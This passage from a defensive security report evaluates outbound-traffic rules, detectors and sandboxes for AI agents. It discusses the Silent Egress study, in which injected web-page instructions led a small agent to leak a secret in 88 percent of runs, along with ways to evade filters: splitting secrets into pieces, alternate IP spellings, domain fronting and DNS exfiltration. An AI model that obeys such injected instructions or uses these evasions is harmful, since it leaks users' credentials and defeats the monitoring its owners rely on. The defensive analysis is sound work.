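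Cisco says the text rule catches outputs that contain secrets and also refer to one of these domains. The printed rule checks only for the domains, so it would match an answer that explains what webhook.site is. A rule that checked for both would raise fewer false alarms but could miss secrets that had been encoded.

The recipe provides two ways to send alerts: a Slack filter and a search in Splunk, a log analysis product. The Splunk search counts matches by user, agent and a correlation identifier that links related records. It looks only for the text rule's name, so it would not count a firewall refusal that involved no model output, such as one caused by a background program. Adding the firewall rule's name to the search would cover these refusals. The Slack filter already includes both names.

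Cisco's documentation also describes firewall rules in two formats. The recipe lists domain endings and has the user reload the policy. In Cisco's *Rule compiler*, each rule has a single destination (a host name, an address or a range), and reloading the policy doesn't change the operating system's firewall, so an administrator has to run the generated commands. Anyone following the recipe should therefore check that the rule works. The recipe's test sends a request through DefenseClaw's own proxy. A second test from a program that doesn't use the proxy would show whether background traffic is covered.

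### Matching a host name and matching text

The firewall rule compares the end of the host name with each listed domain. This method, called suffix matching, lets one entry cover every address under a domain. A careful implementation compares whole parts between the dots, so that `webhook.site` matches `abc.webhook.site` but not `mywebhook.site`, an unrelated domain that anyone could register.

The text rule instead matches `webhook.site` anywhere in a web address, so it would flag `https://docs.example.com/testing-with-webhook.site` even though the host is `docs.example.com` and webhook.site would receive nothing. Blocking on this rule would stop an agent from recommending that article to a developer.

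Text rules can catch addresses that host rules miss. If an agent asks a link-preview service to open an address on a capture service, the request goes to the preview service, and the capture address appears only in a parameter. A host rule would pass this request, but a text rule would match it. Text rules can also find an address in code that an agent has written but not yet run. They are therefore better suited to raising alerts, and host rules to blocking.

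Both kinds of list go out of date. According to *Rule compiler*, DefenseClaw looks up the numeric addresses of permitted domains, such as `api.github.com` in Cisco's example, when it generates the firewall rules. If GitHub later moved that service to new addresses, the firewall would keep permitting the old ones and block the new ones until an administrator regenerated the rules. The agent would lose access to the service but could still connect to whoever received an old address next.

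A block entry can go out of date without anyone noticing, because nothing breaks. If a capture service moves to another domain, the old entry stays on the list but matches nothing. A review date on each entry would help. In Cisco's *Policies*, suppressions (recorded exceptions to a rule) can have an expiry date and a reason, and block entries would benefit from the same fields.

### One address in several spellings

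An IPv4 address such as 169.254.169.254 is a single number of 32 bits, and the dots are a convenience for human readers. To convert it, multiply the first part by 256³, the second by 256² and the third by 256, then add the fourth:

169 × 16,777,216 + 254 × 65,536 + 169 × 256 + 254 = 2,852,039,166

In hexadecimal, the same number is `0xa9fea9fe`. Some programs accept either form instead of the dotted one. Some also accept dotted addresses whose parts are in hexadecimal or octal. Each of the four parts then has three possible spellings, so the whole address has 3⁴ = 81, not counting leading zeros or IPv6 forms. DefenseClaw has hexadecimal, decimal and octal rules because a rule for the familiar spelling would miss these, but a list of spellings still misses any that its writer didn't think of.

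Matching is more reliable if the software first converts every address to one standard form, a step called *normalisation*. The software reads the host from the web address in the same way as the program that will make the request, looks up the host if it is a name, and converts the result to a number, which it compares with the forbidden range. For the link-local range, which contains the metadata address, the test is a single division. Every address from 169.254.0.0 to 169.254.255.255, divided by 65,536 and rounded down, gives 43,518, and no other IPv4 address does. This one rule replaces a list of spellings and also covers the other addresses in the range. Its result is reliable only if the program then connects to the address that the software checked.

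*Kubernetes Pod Exec Cloud Instance Metadata Access* (2026), a rule from the search and security software company Elastic, shows both approaches. It examines the log of commands run inside containers through Kubernetes. The log stores these commands URL-encoded, so the rule decodes them first. It then looks for the metadata address in dotted, decimal or hexadecimal form, and for cloud providers' host names and paths.

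The rule also labels each match with a cloud provider, but it checks for the numeric address first and labels any command containing it as AWS. Azure uses the same address, so a theft on an Azure machine could be labeled AWS. An investigator should check where the machine runs before deciding which credentials to cancel. The rule can also miss requests from agents, because a program already running in a container can contact the metadata service without creating an entry in this log.

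### What DefenseClaw does by default

A matching rule doesn't necessarily block anything. In Cisco's *Defaults*, each profile has a severity at which DefenseClaw blocks and a lower one at which it raises an alert. In action mode, those thresholds have the following effects on the 18 rules in the c2 category.

| Profile | 6 metadata rules (critical) | 8 service and 2 DNS rules (high) | Canary Tokens and Pastebin (medium) |
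|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Block | Alert | Log only |
| Default | Block | Alert | Alert |
| Strict | Block | Block | Block |

With the default profile, a tool call that posts a key to webhook.site raises an alert but still goes ahead, unless a firewall rule or another match stops it. Cisco says it deliberately made these settings conservative so that an upgrade doesn't start blocking a customer's traffic.

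Cisco's pages are inconsistent about whether findings are blocked by default. According to *Policies*, high-severity findings are denied by default and medium ones are referred to a person. *Overview* states that high and critical findings can block in action mode if the owner has configured them to. The April project description lists *observe mode*, which only logs, as the default, but *Defaults* shows the setup command writing action mode into the configuration. An owner can find out which behavior applies by sending a harmless test request to a listed service.

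The second important default is that DefenseClaw *fails open*, meaning that it lets an action through when its check fails. DefenseClaw connects to many agents through hooks, points at which the agent pauses and asks an outside program for a decision. Cisco's *Fail modes* explains that the hook lets the action through with a warning if the gateway gives an unusable answer, and that the action also goes through if the gateway can't be reached. Each case has its own setting. Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool whenever the gateway restarts is worse than a brief gap in monitoring. It recommends making both cases *fail closed*, so that the agent stops when the check fails, only for regulated systems that serve several customers.

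That choice is reasonable on a laptop where the rules mostly produce alerts. It is harder to defend for an unattended agent with access to customer data, because the protection stops whenever the gateway does. An owner who keeps the default should at least be alerted when the gateway stops. Some agents offer no choice. Cisco's *Capability Matrix* lists no fail-closed option for Hermes or Windsurf, and contradicts itself about GitHub's command-line agent.

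The third default is that the *model judge*, a language model that runs a second check on suspicious text, is off. Cisco says it is off to keep costs predictable. If the owner turns it on, the standard method applies the patterns first and then runs the judge. But Cisco sets the output of the agent's own model to be checked by patterns only, so turning on the judge doesn't by itself add a second check there. The option to ask a person before a risky action is also off, and alerts go only to a local log file until the owner connects another destination.

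Some text may not reach the rules. Tool results can contain hostile instructions, but the check on them described in Cisco's *Sensitive tools* covers only tools named in a configuration file. If an agent reads web pages, its owner should confirm that the fetch tool is on that list or that another check covers the pages when they enter the prompt.

Coverage also depends on how DefenseClaw connects to the agent. *Capability Matrix* lists nine agents. For OpenClaw and ZeptoClaw, DefenseClaw sits between the agent and its model provider. For the other seven, including Claude Code and Codex, it relies on hooks, and Cisco warns that a hook can't block a request the agent hasn't submitted to it. This includes requests from a program the agent started earlier. ClawHub's page describes software for OpenClaw that redirects only requests to model providers through the gateway, so other web traffic still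 needs a check on the tool call or a firewall.

### Rules that combine several conditions

A rule can reduce false alarms by requiring more than a suspicious destination. Elastic's *Cloud Instance Metadata Credential Path HTTP Request* raises an alert if a GET request goes to the metadata address, uses a path that returns credentials on AWS, Google or Azure, and comes from a suspicious source. A source is suspicious if it is a common scripting program or web server, runs from a temporary or home folder, or identifies itself as one of a list of tools. The rule needs only one form of the metadata address because it applies to network traffic, where the operating system has already converted every spelling to the same number.

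The rule needs software on the machine that records network traffic, reads the HTTP requests and notes which program sent each one. The software can do this without decryption because metadata services use plain HTTP. The rule would still detect a theft if version 2 of the AWS service were required, since the final request for credentials is still a GET to the same path. The rule runs every five minutes, so the thief may have the credentials for several minutes before the alert. Elastic advises replacing credentials that may have leaked and reviewing what the role did afterwards.

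Elastic lists the cloud platform's own agents and scripts that set up new machines as sources of false positives. AI agents are likely to be a third. Many run on Python or Node.js, both on the rule's list of programs, and the cloud provider's libraries request credentials the same way a thief would. Elastic suggests exempting known cases by group of machines or by user agent, the name a program sends to identify itself in a request. Exempting a group of machines is safer because a program can send any user agent, but the exemption also hides real thefts on those machines. Elastic rates this rule medium severity and its Kubernetes rule high, perhaps because people seldom run such commands in a container by hand.

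Elastic's noise ratings for its other rules show how much the choice of destination matters. It gave a low rating to a rule for package installers and script programs that contact security-testing domains, such as those behind oast.fun, in a September 2026 version listed in the detection.fyi rule catalogue. It gave a high rating to a rule for connections to commonly abused web services, which blend in with everyday traffic. A rule for unsigned programs and scripts that look up the addresses of language model services, as malware like SesameOp might do, also had a high rating. These ratings are Elastic's own, not measurements from a particular company.

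The same catalogue includes a rule that flags AI tools on Macs when they contact an unusual domain. It is a "new terms" rule, a type that raises an alert when a value hasn't appeared in recent history. It needs no list of bad destinations and could catch an attacker's new domain. Its noise rating is medium, but an agent that does web research visits new domains in nearly every task.

MITRE's detection strategy for webhooks combines events over time. The Linux entry looks for a program that reads sensitive files and then posts encoded or bulky data to a webhook address. The Windows entry also looks for the launch of an unusual program, such as a scripting tool that office workers rarely use. Similar entries cover macOS, servers that run virtual machines, and online services. Each entry lists the logs that the defender has to collect.

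MITRE wrote these ATT&CK entries for ordinary computers, and they are less useful on machines where an agent works. The Linux entry suggests watching for curl and wget, two common download programs that coding agents use all the time. Reading a file and then sending data is also normal for an agent, because its model usually runs on someone else's server. A rule that detects this sequence still works if the defender limits it to sensitive files, such as stored keys, and to webhook addresses outside the company. One of MITRE's example addresses for Discord includes the path, which a firewall can't read without decryption. The Slack example is the address of its general API, but incoming webhooks use a different host, `hooks.slack.com`, which the defender has to add.

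Datadog's rule *Malware command and control attack* raises a high-severity alert only when two signs occur in the same execution context, roughly a process and the others it starts. One is suspicious communication, such as a connection to a paste site, a tunnel, a security-testing domain or a chat room used for remote control. The other is a sign that someone is preparing or moving data, such as creating an archive, decoding Base64 or running a file synchronisation tool.

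Requiring two signs reduces false alarms. Suppose that out of 10,000 harmless agent sessions, 200 (2 percent) include suspicious communication and 500 include signs of data preparation. Alerting on each sign would produce up to 700 false alarms. If the two were unrelated, only about 10 sessions, or 2 percent of the 500, would have both. The real number would probably be higher, since a coding task that downloads an example from a paste site may also unpack an archive. However, the rule would miss an agent that leaks a key in one web request, because that requires no archive or file tool. Like the c2 category in DefenseClaw, Datadog's rule recognises remote control by the destination and the tools involved and doesn't consider the interval between requests.

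### SkillGate: patterns first, then a model

A defender can also use patterns to choose what a language model should examine, instead of adding conditions to the patterns. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on skill files, the instructions that an agent loads with a skill. The tool checks a file before the agent installs it, which is earlier than the outbound rules above apply, but many of its patterns describe the same behaviour, including 27 for exfiltration and 21 for command and control.

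SkillGate has 530 patterns, 428 derived from MITRE ATT&CK and 102 taken from Sigma, a shared format for detection rules. If no pattern matches, SkillGate accepts the file. Otherwise, it takes up to 500 characters on each side of each match and sends these extracts, up to 8,000 characters in total, to a model, by default OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. The model labels the file safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence score. SkillGate blocks files labeled malicious with a score of at least 0.7 and sets aside suspicious ones for a person to review.

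The test set contained 1,500 real skills that the team treated as harmless and 150 malicious ones written for the purpose.

| Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged | Files sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 90% | 27.1% | 0 |
| SkillGate (patterns, then extracts) | 76.9% | 1.13% | 540 |
| Model reads every file | 80.4% | 1.76% | 1,650 |

The patterns alone caught the most but flagged 406 harmless files, because legitimate documentation also mentions keys, downloads and encoded text. The model cleared all but an average of 17 of these, but it also cleared about 20 malicious files that the patterns had caught. The design can't catch more than the patterns do, since a file that matches none of them never reaches the model.

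SkillGate used 77 percent fewer input tokens than having the model read every file. Files with no match took about 0.14 seconds and the others about 2.2 seconds, which is acceptable when someone installs a skill. For outbound requests, the total delay depends on how often the patterns match. If an agent made 500 requests a day and a third of them needed the model, as in this test, it would wait about seven minutes a day.

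SkillGate's warnings are more likely to be correct when malicious skills are more common. If 1 percent of 10,000 skills were malicious, it would catch 77 of them and wrongly flag about 112 others, so about 41 percent of its warnings would be correct. With patterns alone, about 3 percent of warnings would be correct. Yang and colleagues cite a report that roughly 20 percent of the skills listed on ClawHub in February 2026 were malicious. At that rate, about 94 percent of SkillGate's warnings would be correct.

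The team also tested Skill Scanner, the Cisco tool that DefenseClaw uses to check skills. According to Cisco's project description, DefenseClaw automatically blocks a skill with a high or critical finding. At that threshold, the scanner's rules caught only 10 of the 150 malicious files and flagged 19 harmless ones. Including medium findings raised this to 71 malicious files and 261 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues built the competing tool, and their malicious examples were handmade, so the scanner may do better against the malware Cisco designed it for. Still, the result suggests that a severity threshold which keeps false alarms low can also let most attacks through.

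SkillGate's result has similar limits. The number of false alarms ranged from 7 to 24 across three runs because the model doesn't always give the same answer. More importantly, the evaluation assumed an attacker who didn't know about SkillGate and hadn't read its public patterns. An attacker who had read them could try to write a file that matched none, and the model would never examine it.

The optional judge in Cisco's DefenseClaw can cover part of this gap. In the standard method, the judge can examine text in which the patterns found nothing, and this check is on by default once the judge is enabled. It costs more because harmless text also goes to the model, and an attacker could try to influence the judge as well as the agent through the text.

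## How well the rules and filters do in tests

SkillGate's test covered files that an agent loads before it starts work. Fewer tests cover the requests an agent sends while it is working. Lan and colleagues at eBay published one of these, the Silent Egress study, in February 2026. They concluded that network filters stop leaks and that warnings in the prompt mostly don't. Their evidence against the warnings is reasonable, but their evidence for the filters is much weaker because several of the filters were bound to match the one attack tested.

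### The 480 runs

The study's small agent, which uses a 7-billion-parameter model, had to summarise web pages that contained a hostile instruction. The team put the instruction in the page's title, description tag, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. The team ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In another 120 runs on harmless pages, the agent never contacted the team's collection server.

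The agent sent data out in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 percent. The 89 percent in the paper's abstract matches the runs with redirects, 213 of 240. When the instruction asked for a single request, the agent complied in 238 of 240 runs, regardless of where the instruction appeared on the page. When the instruction asked for the data in pieces, the agent complied in 185 of 240 runs, probably because each extra step gave a small model another chance to fail. A person checking only the agent's answers would have noticed about 21 of the 423 leaks, or 5 percent.

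Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used undisguised instructions. But the exposed secret and the minimal standing instructions favoured the attacker, as they acknowledge, so the rate for real products could be higher or lower than 88 percent.

The team tested no commercial models, partly to avoid breaking their terms of service, but argued that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. Mousseau provides some evidence on this in *A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection*. He gave 30 models from nine providers a financial report to summarise and a tool for sending messages. When the hostile instruction in the report was obvious, 37 percent of the models sent out the secret key. When it resembled a routine office procedure, 73 percent did. Three Anthropic models kept the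 key both times. The test used one document, Mousseau promotes his own supervision tool, and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have since had successors. Still, the results suggest that the eBay result isn't limited to small models.

### Filters that were bound to match

The team then tested eight defences on one of the 16 combinations, in which the page's body held the instruction, there were no redirects, and a single request carried the secret. It ran each defence, and a baseline with no defence, 30 times.

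| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

Lan and colleagues tested an allowlist of four permitted domains against an attacker's domain, evil-collector.net, that was clearly outside any reasonable list. The test confirmed that the filter was running, but it did not cover an attacker who uses a host the company permits. The team acknowledges that attackers can go through a compromised legitimate site or an open redirect, a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address.

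The filter called redirect detection refuses bare IP addresses, eight domain endings such as .xyz, and paths that contain any of five words, including "collect". As the paper describes it, the filter doesn't follow redirects. The paper's sample attack sends the key to a path called `/collect` on a domain with none of the listed endings, so that word probably accounts for every refusal, and an attacker could have named the path something else. This test involved no redirects, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim that analysing redirect chains is effective.

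The keyword filter has a similar problem. It blocks addresses containing any of nine patterns, including "secret" and "api_key". The paper's sample key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, contains both if the filter ignores capitals. Real keys rarely contain words that describe them, and only one of the nine patterns resembles the start of a real key. The others are words that may appear near a key but also appear in harmless addresses. For example, "auth" is part of "author", so the filter would block many blogs' author pages.

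These filters shouldn't affect how often the model tries, because they act on a request after the model has written it. Yet attempts fell from 30 in the baseline to 25, 7 and 0. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when such monitoring is active, but nothing in their description of the entropy filter would make the model aware of it. For the keyword filter, they suggest that the model sometimes encoded the key and so didn't trigger the filter. Those requests would then have gone out, but the team recorded no leaks. A recording fault could explain the figures, for instance if the software logged some refused requests as never attempted. Until someone repeats the test, the zeros for the keyword and entropy filters are poor evidence that these filters work.

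Thirty runs are also too few to measure leak rates precisely. Even if the count of zero leaks in 30 is correct, the true rate could be nearly 10 percent, and the difference between 20 leaks and 17 could easily be chance. The finding about prompts holds despite these doubts, at least for this model. The tags changed nothing, and the best prompt defence still let data out in more than half the runs.

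### What an entropy filter measures

The entropy filter refuses a request if a value in its address is longer than 10 characters and has an entropy above 4.0 bits per character. Shannon entropy depends on how evenly a text uses its characters. If pᵢ is the share of the text taken up by the i-th distinct character, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A text that repeats one character has an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest when every character is different. Each character in a text of length n then has a share of 1/n, so the formula gives log₂ n. Since log₂ 16 is 4, no value of 16 characters or fewer can exceed the threshold of 4, however random it is.

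The number of available characters also limits entropy. Hexadecimal text uses only 16 different symbols, so its entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character at any length. Many services issue hexadecimal keys, so a filter needs a lower threshold for them.

| Value in the request | Characters | Bits per character | Result with a threshold of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four-character piece of a key | 4 | At most 2 | Passes |
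| Any 16-character password | 16 | At most 4 | Passes |
| A hexadecimal key | Any | At most 4 | Passes |
| The sample key from the study | 20 | 3.85 | Passes |
| The same key in Base64 | 28 | 4.09 | Refused |
| A random 40-character key | 40 | About 4.8 | Refused |
| "cheap direct flights from london to tokyo in early november" | 59 | 4.06 | Refused |

The filter catches the long random keys it was designed for, but it would miss the study's own sample key and block an ordinary search for flights. Long enough passages of ordinary English have an entropy of about 4 bits per character, so many search queries fall near the threshold of 4.0. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would let most of them through and still catch a typical 40-character key, but it would also raise the minimum length of a detectable value from 17 characters to 23.

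Lan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0 percent, meaning that the agent never contacted the attacker's server in the 120 runs on harmless pages, which contained no injected instructions. This is not the filters' false alarm rate, as the team didn't measure how many legitimate requests the filters would refuse.

### A secret sent in pieces

In half of the 480 runs, the hostile instruction told the agent to split the secret across four requests, which Lan and colleagues call sharded exfiltration. Their example cuts the sample key into four-character pieces. A piece such as "ET_A" looks like any short code in a web address. It is too short for the entropy filter and contains none of the keyword filter's patterns.

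The study measures the effect with Leak@k, the share of runs in which some sensitive data appears in the first k requests. Leak@1 was 96.7 percent with single requests and 26.3 percent with split ones, hence the paper's claim that splitting reduces leakage in a single request by 73 percent. The paper reports a lower Leak@3 for split requests, 15.8 percent, which is impossible under its definition because any run that leaks data in its first request also leaks data in its first three.

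Leak@1 is defined to count any fragment of the secret, and the agent sent something to the attacker in 77 percent of the split runs. If those requests carried pieces of the key, Leak@1 should have been close to 77 percent, which the reported figure is not. The software may have looked for longer fragments than the agent sent, in which case the 73 percent reduction would partly reflect leaks it missed. The study also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but gives no value for it. The four pieces in its printed example cover only the first 16 of the key's 20 characters.

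The abstract says that splitting data across requests bypasses simple data loss prevention (filters that look for sensitive data on its way out). None of the defence runs tested this, because they all used single requests. The claim is still believable, because a four-character value has at most 2 bits of entropy per character, and no entropy threshold that tolerates normal traffic could catch that.

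A filter can catch split secrets only if it stores earlier requests. It can keep the values each session sends to each host, join them in order, and check the joined text. In the paper's example, the keyword filter would match after the second piece, when the joined text reads "SECRET_A". An entropy filter would need at least 17 characters, which it would have only after the fifth piece.

A running total of the data sent doesn't depend on the order of the pieces, and it also helps against slow theft. Zhang and Pei recommend quotas on each tool's data volume and the entropy of its URL parameters, and Lan and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests in a session. Even a separate total for each host can miss a key sent to a busy host. An agent that makes 500 searches of 59 characters a day sends its search engine about 29,500 characters, and a 40-character key would add 0.14 percent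 to that.

### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

Suppose a company's agents make a million outbound requests a day and ten of them are hostile. If a rule catches 90 percent of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, it will raise nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs 84 hours of work a day. If the rule blocks requests instead, about 1,000 legitimate requests fail daily. The rule hardly seems noisy for an individual agent, though. If the million requests came from 2,000 agents making 500 each, each agent would trigger a false alarm about once every two days.

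Catching more attacks barely helps, because 99 percent of the alarms would still be false even if the rule caught all ten. Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more, as the table shows for the same million requests and nine real alarms.

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
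| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

The base rate is the share of hostile requests in all traffic, and the problem arises whenever it is very low. The problem is milder for skills because malicious ones can make up a fifth of a public registry. It is probably much worse for outbound requests from a well-run company, where very few are likely to be hostile.

### Tests on tool descriptions, messages and skills

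Published tests of pattern rules for agents mostly report either false alarm rates well above 0.1 percent or low catch rates. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage filter for MCP traffic whose first stage uses pattern rules. Tested separately, six of its pattern detectors each caught between 97 and 100 percent of the kind of attack they were made for. Together, the first-stage patterns caught only 39 percent of attacks in a mixed test set.

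The difference comes partly from the mixture, since a detector for database attacks isn't built to find other kinds. It also comes from the team's decision to make the keyword patterns stricter and leave the remaining attacks to the later stages. The first settings missed few attacks but flagged many harmless descriptions, and a match at this stage means immediate rejection. The printed percentages are consistent with the patterns flagging 168 of 432 malicious samples and 4 of 621 harmless ones. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.6 percent, six times the rate in the example above.

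Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested four text patterns on messages between travel-planning agents. A language model wrote the 1,000 messages, half of them attacks. The patterns caught 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 medium or hard ones. They also flagged 50 of the 500 harmless messages. The test was designed to be hard for the patterns. The difficulty levels largely corresponded to whether an attack contained the phrases in the patterns, and some harmless messages were written to quote those phrases.

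Their results also show that the benefit of adding patterns depends on the model and how the two are combined. Gemma 4, an open model with 12 billion parameters, caught 419 of the 500 attacks on its own. Adding the patterns caught no further attacks and raised false alarms from 57 to 84. When only the two most precise patterns could raise an alarm by themselves and Gemma judged every other message, the results were the same as Gemma's alone, but 89 messages needed no call to the model. Gemma took about nine seconds per message on a laptop, while the patterns took a few hundredths of a millisecond. The smaller model Qwen3 caught only 217 attacks on its own. Adding the patterns and a check for suspicious repetition raised this to 276, but raised false alarms from 11 to 58.

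*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. A different team built SkillGate. Four of the detectors can work with rules alone, and the table shows them beside the other two tests.

| Rules | What they examined | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
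|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own moderation rules | Skills | 7% | 0% |
| Four text patterns (Gosmar and Dahl) | Messages between agents | 26% | 10% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | Skills | 36% | 12% |
| First stage of MCP-Guard (Xing and colleagues) | Mostly tool descriptions | 39% | 0.6% |
| Nvidia's SkillSpector | Skills | 52% | 17% |
| skillscan-security, a community tool | Skills | 85% | 50% |

Every set of rules in the table that catches most attacks also flags at least one in six harmless items. SkillGate's patterns fit the same trend, catching 90 percent of attacks and flagging 27 percent of harmless items. The rows come from different test sets, so small differences between them mean little.

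Yang, Ying and colleagues read the detectors' findings to learn why the detectors made mistakes. Just over a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to keys, settings or local files, and almost half of those were normal use of a service. For example, detectors blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent its key to the company that had issued it. An outbound rule has the same problem when an agent logs in somewhere, because the key leaves the machine whether the request is legitimate or hostile.

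Cisco's rules missed 566 malicious skills. In 277 cases no rule covered the behaviour, and in 149 the skill's malicious instructions were in ordinary language. In another 134 a rule matched, but its severity was too low to block the skill. Lowering the threshold would catch these but cause more false alarms.

Adding a language model helped a great deal. The best combination, the tool skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6, caught 93 percent of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. That may be good enough for screening a skill marketplace. But on a million requests a day, the same false alarm rate would mean 63,000 false alarms daily, and skill-vetter took 78 seconds per skill.

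Results for a single tool can vary widely between tests. Counting only high and critical findings, the SkillGate team found that Skill Scanner's rules caught 7 percent of malicious skills and flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. Yang, Ying and colleagues used the same severity cutoff and measured 36 and 12 percent. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports 91 and 55 percent for a conventional configuration of the scanner, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The tests used different samples, and probably different versions and settings. A vendor could accurately quote any of these results, so a buyer should ask what the test set contained and what counted as a detection.

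Rules about behaviour have the same problem as rules about text. Gosmar and Dahl tested a check for bursts and repeated questions on 100 longer conversations. It caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones, including every case of repeated probing, but also flagged all 25 in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found something similar when they tried to detect unapproved agents on office computers. They built "behavioural twins", programs that act like an agent but talk to a service that isn't a language model. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also considered which service a program was talking to, flagged none, but it saw an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test used 12 artificial agents on one workstation, so the rates may not carry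 over to a company's network. The need to consider which service a program is talking to probably does carry over, and it applies to beacons and scheduled jobs too.

### What no test has measured

The test set that most directly covers outbound rules is agent-egress-bench, which Waldrep describes in *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn*. It has 151 cases, including secrets in addresses, headers and request bodies, and 37 harmless cases that a tool must let through. When he wrote, the only published scores were for his own product, Pipelock. It blocked 96.2 percent of the attacks that applied to it and none of the harmless cases, but it stopped only half of the secrets in request bodies.

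Waldrep deserves credit for publishing the poor results, but a vendor's score on its own benchmark is weak evidence. The 37 harmless cases are also far too few, because zero false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of almost 8 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

None of these studies measured false alarms on the live outbound traffic of working agents, the number a company most needs before it turns on blocking. None measured how well DefenseClaw's 18 command-and-control rules perform. None tested a timing rule for beacons on machines where agents run scheduled jobs, or a rule that watches for an agent's requests to a metadata service.

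Real attackers may also be harder to catch than the ones in these tests. Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapts to the filters may evade them. They didn't test channels such as DNS lookups, or secrets split into parts. A useful experiment would let the attacker read the rules first and count a leak only when the complete secret arrived.

The share of real traffic that is hostile is also unknown, and every rule's usefulness depends on it. The figure of ten in a million used above is an assumption. If it were really 1,000 in a million, the same rule would raise 900 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, and checking them would be a sensible use of an analyst's time.

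## Controls that do not depend on recognising an attack

A detection rule has to be almost perfect to pick ten hostile requests out of a million. An owner can avoid that problem by deciding in advance where an agent may connect, and by keeping valuable data and credentials out of its reach. An *egress allowlist* names the permitted destinations, and the software refuses requests to any other, whether they result from a hostile page, a backdoor or an honest mistake.

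### Where the check sits

A harness can check an address against the allowlist before it runs a fetch tool. This check doesn't cover programs that the agent starts, and an agent that can edit its own settings may be able to edit the list.

The check is more dependable when it runs outside the agent's reach. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox that can reach the network only through a proxy running outside it. On Linux, each command runs in its own network namespace, which has no connection to the real network. On macOS, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. A hostile program that ignores the proxy can't connect to anything. Docker's sandboxes for agents work similarly and block protocols other than HTTP and HTTPS.

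To make an HTTPS request, a program first sends the proxy the name of the host. The proxy checks the name and opens the connection, and the program encrypts everything it sends after that. The proxy can therefore refuse an unknown host, but it can't tell whether a program is downloading from GitHub or uploading stolen code to it. It also can't check that the encrypted request names the same host. In *domain fronting*, a program gives the proxy a permitted name and puts a different one inside the encrypted request, which can work if the same hosting network serves both. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox could do this.

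A proxy that decrypts traffic closes both gaps. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. Some programs reject the substitute certificate, and the proxy becomes a valuable target because it handles every password unencrypted.

DNS lookups have to go through the same check, because an attacker can otherwise send data out inside the names being looked up, as BeyondTrust showed with Amazon's Code Interpreter. The proxy should do the lookups itself, and only for permitted names.

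The proxy should also check the address that a permitted name resolves to. Claude Code's proxy refuses a permitted name that resolves only to a local address, such as the metadata service. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the name resolved to. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar check, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but does not eliminate it.

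### Network settings of three coding agents

The table compares Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, as their makers documented them between May and October 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for shell commands | Sandbox off | No network access | Firewall on |
| Permitted hosts at the start | None once the sandbox is on; the user decides on each new host | None; in the cloud, the user can choose a preset list | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list, mostly for downloading software |
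| Limit to read-only methods | Not among the built-in settings described | Optional | Not described |
| Not covered | Web fetch tool, MCP servers, hooks | Cloud setup scripts; web search has its own setting | MCP servers, setup steps |
| Limitation the maker states | Doesn't inspect encrypted traffic | Lookup check is incomplete | Sophisticated attacks may get past it |

Codex has the strictest default. Its cloud version runs setup scripts with internet access, then disconnects before the agent starts work. On a user's own machine, however, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the separate network proxy. A user who changes only the first setting may wrongly believe that an allowlist is in force.

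The network limit on Codex's commands also doesn't cover everything Codex can do. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) mentions a flaw, reported that April, that let hostile text extract whole emails from Codex in its default permissions mode without any user action. PromptArmor sells AI security monitoring and doesn't explain how the emails got out, but the flaw is still a reason to review plugins that connect an agent to a mailbox separately from the agent's network setting.

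By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it, and a rule that already permits the command also approves the retry. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. A user who permanently approves a new host for a sandboxed command also permits the web fetch tool to contact it, because Claude Code saves the approval as a rule for that tool.

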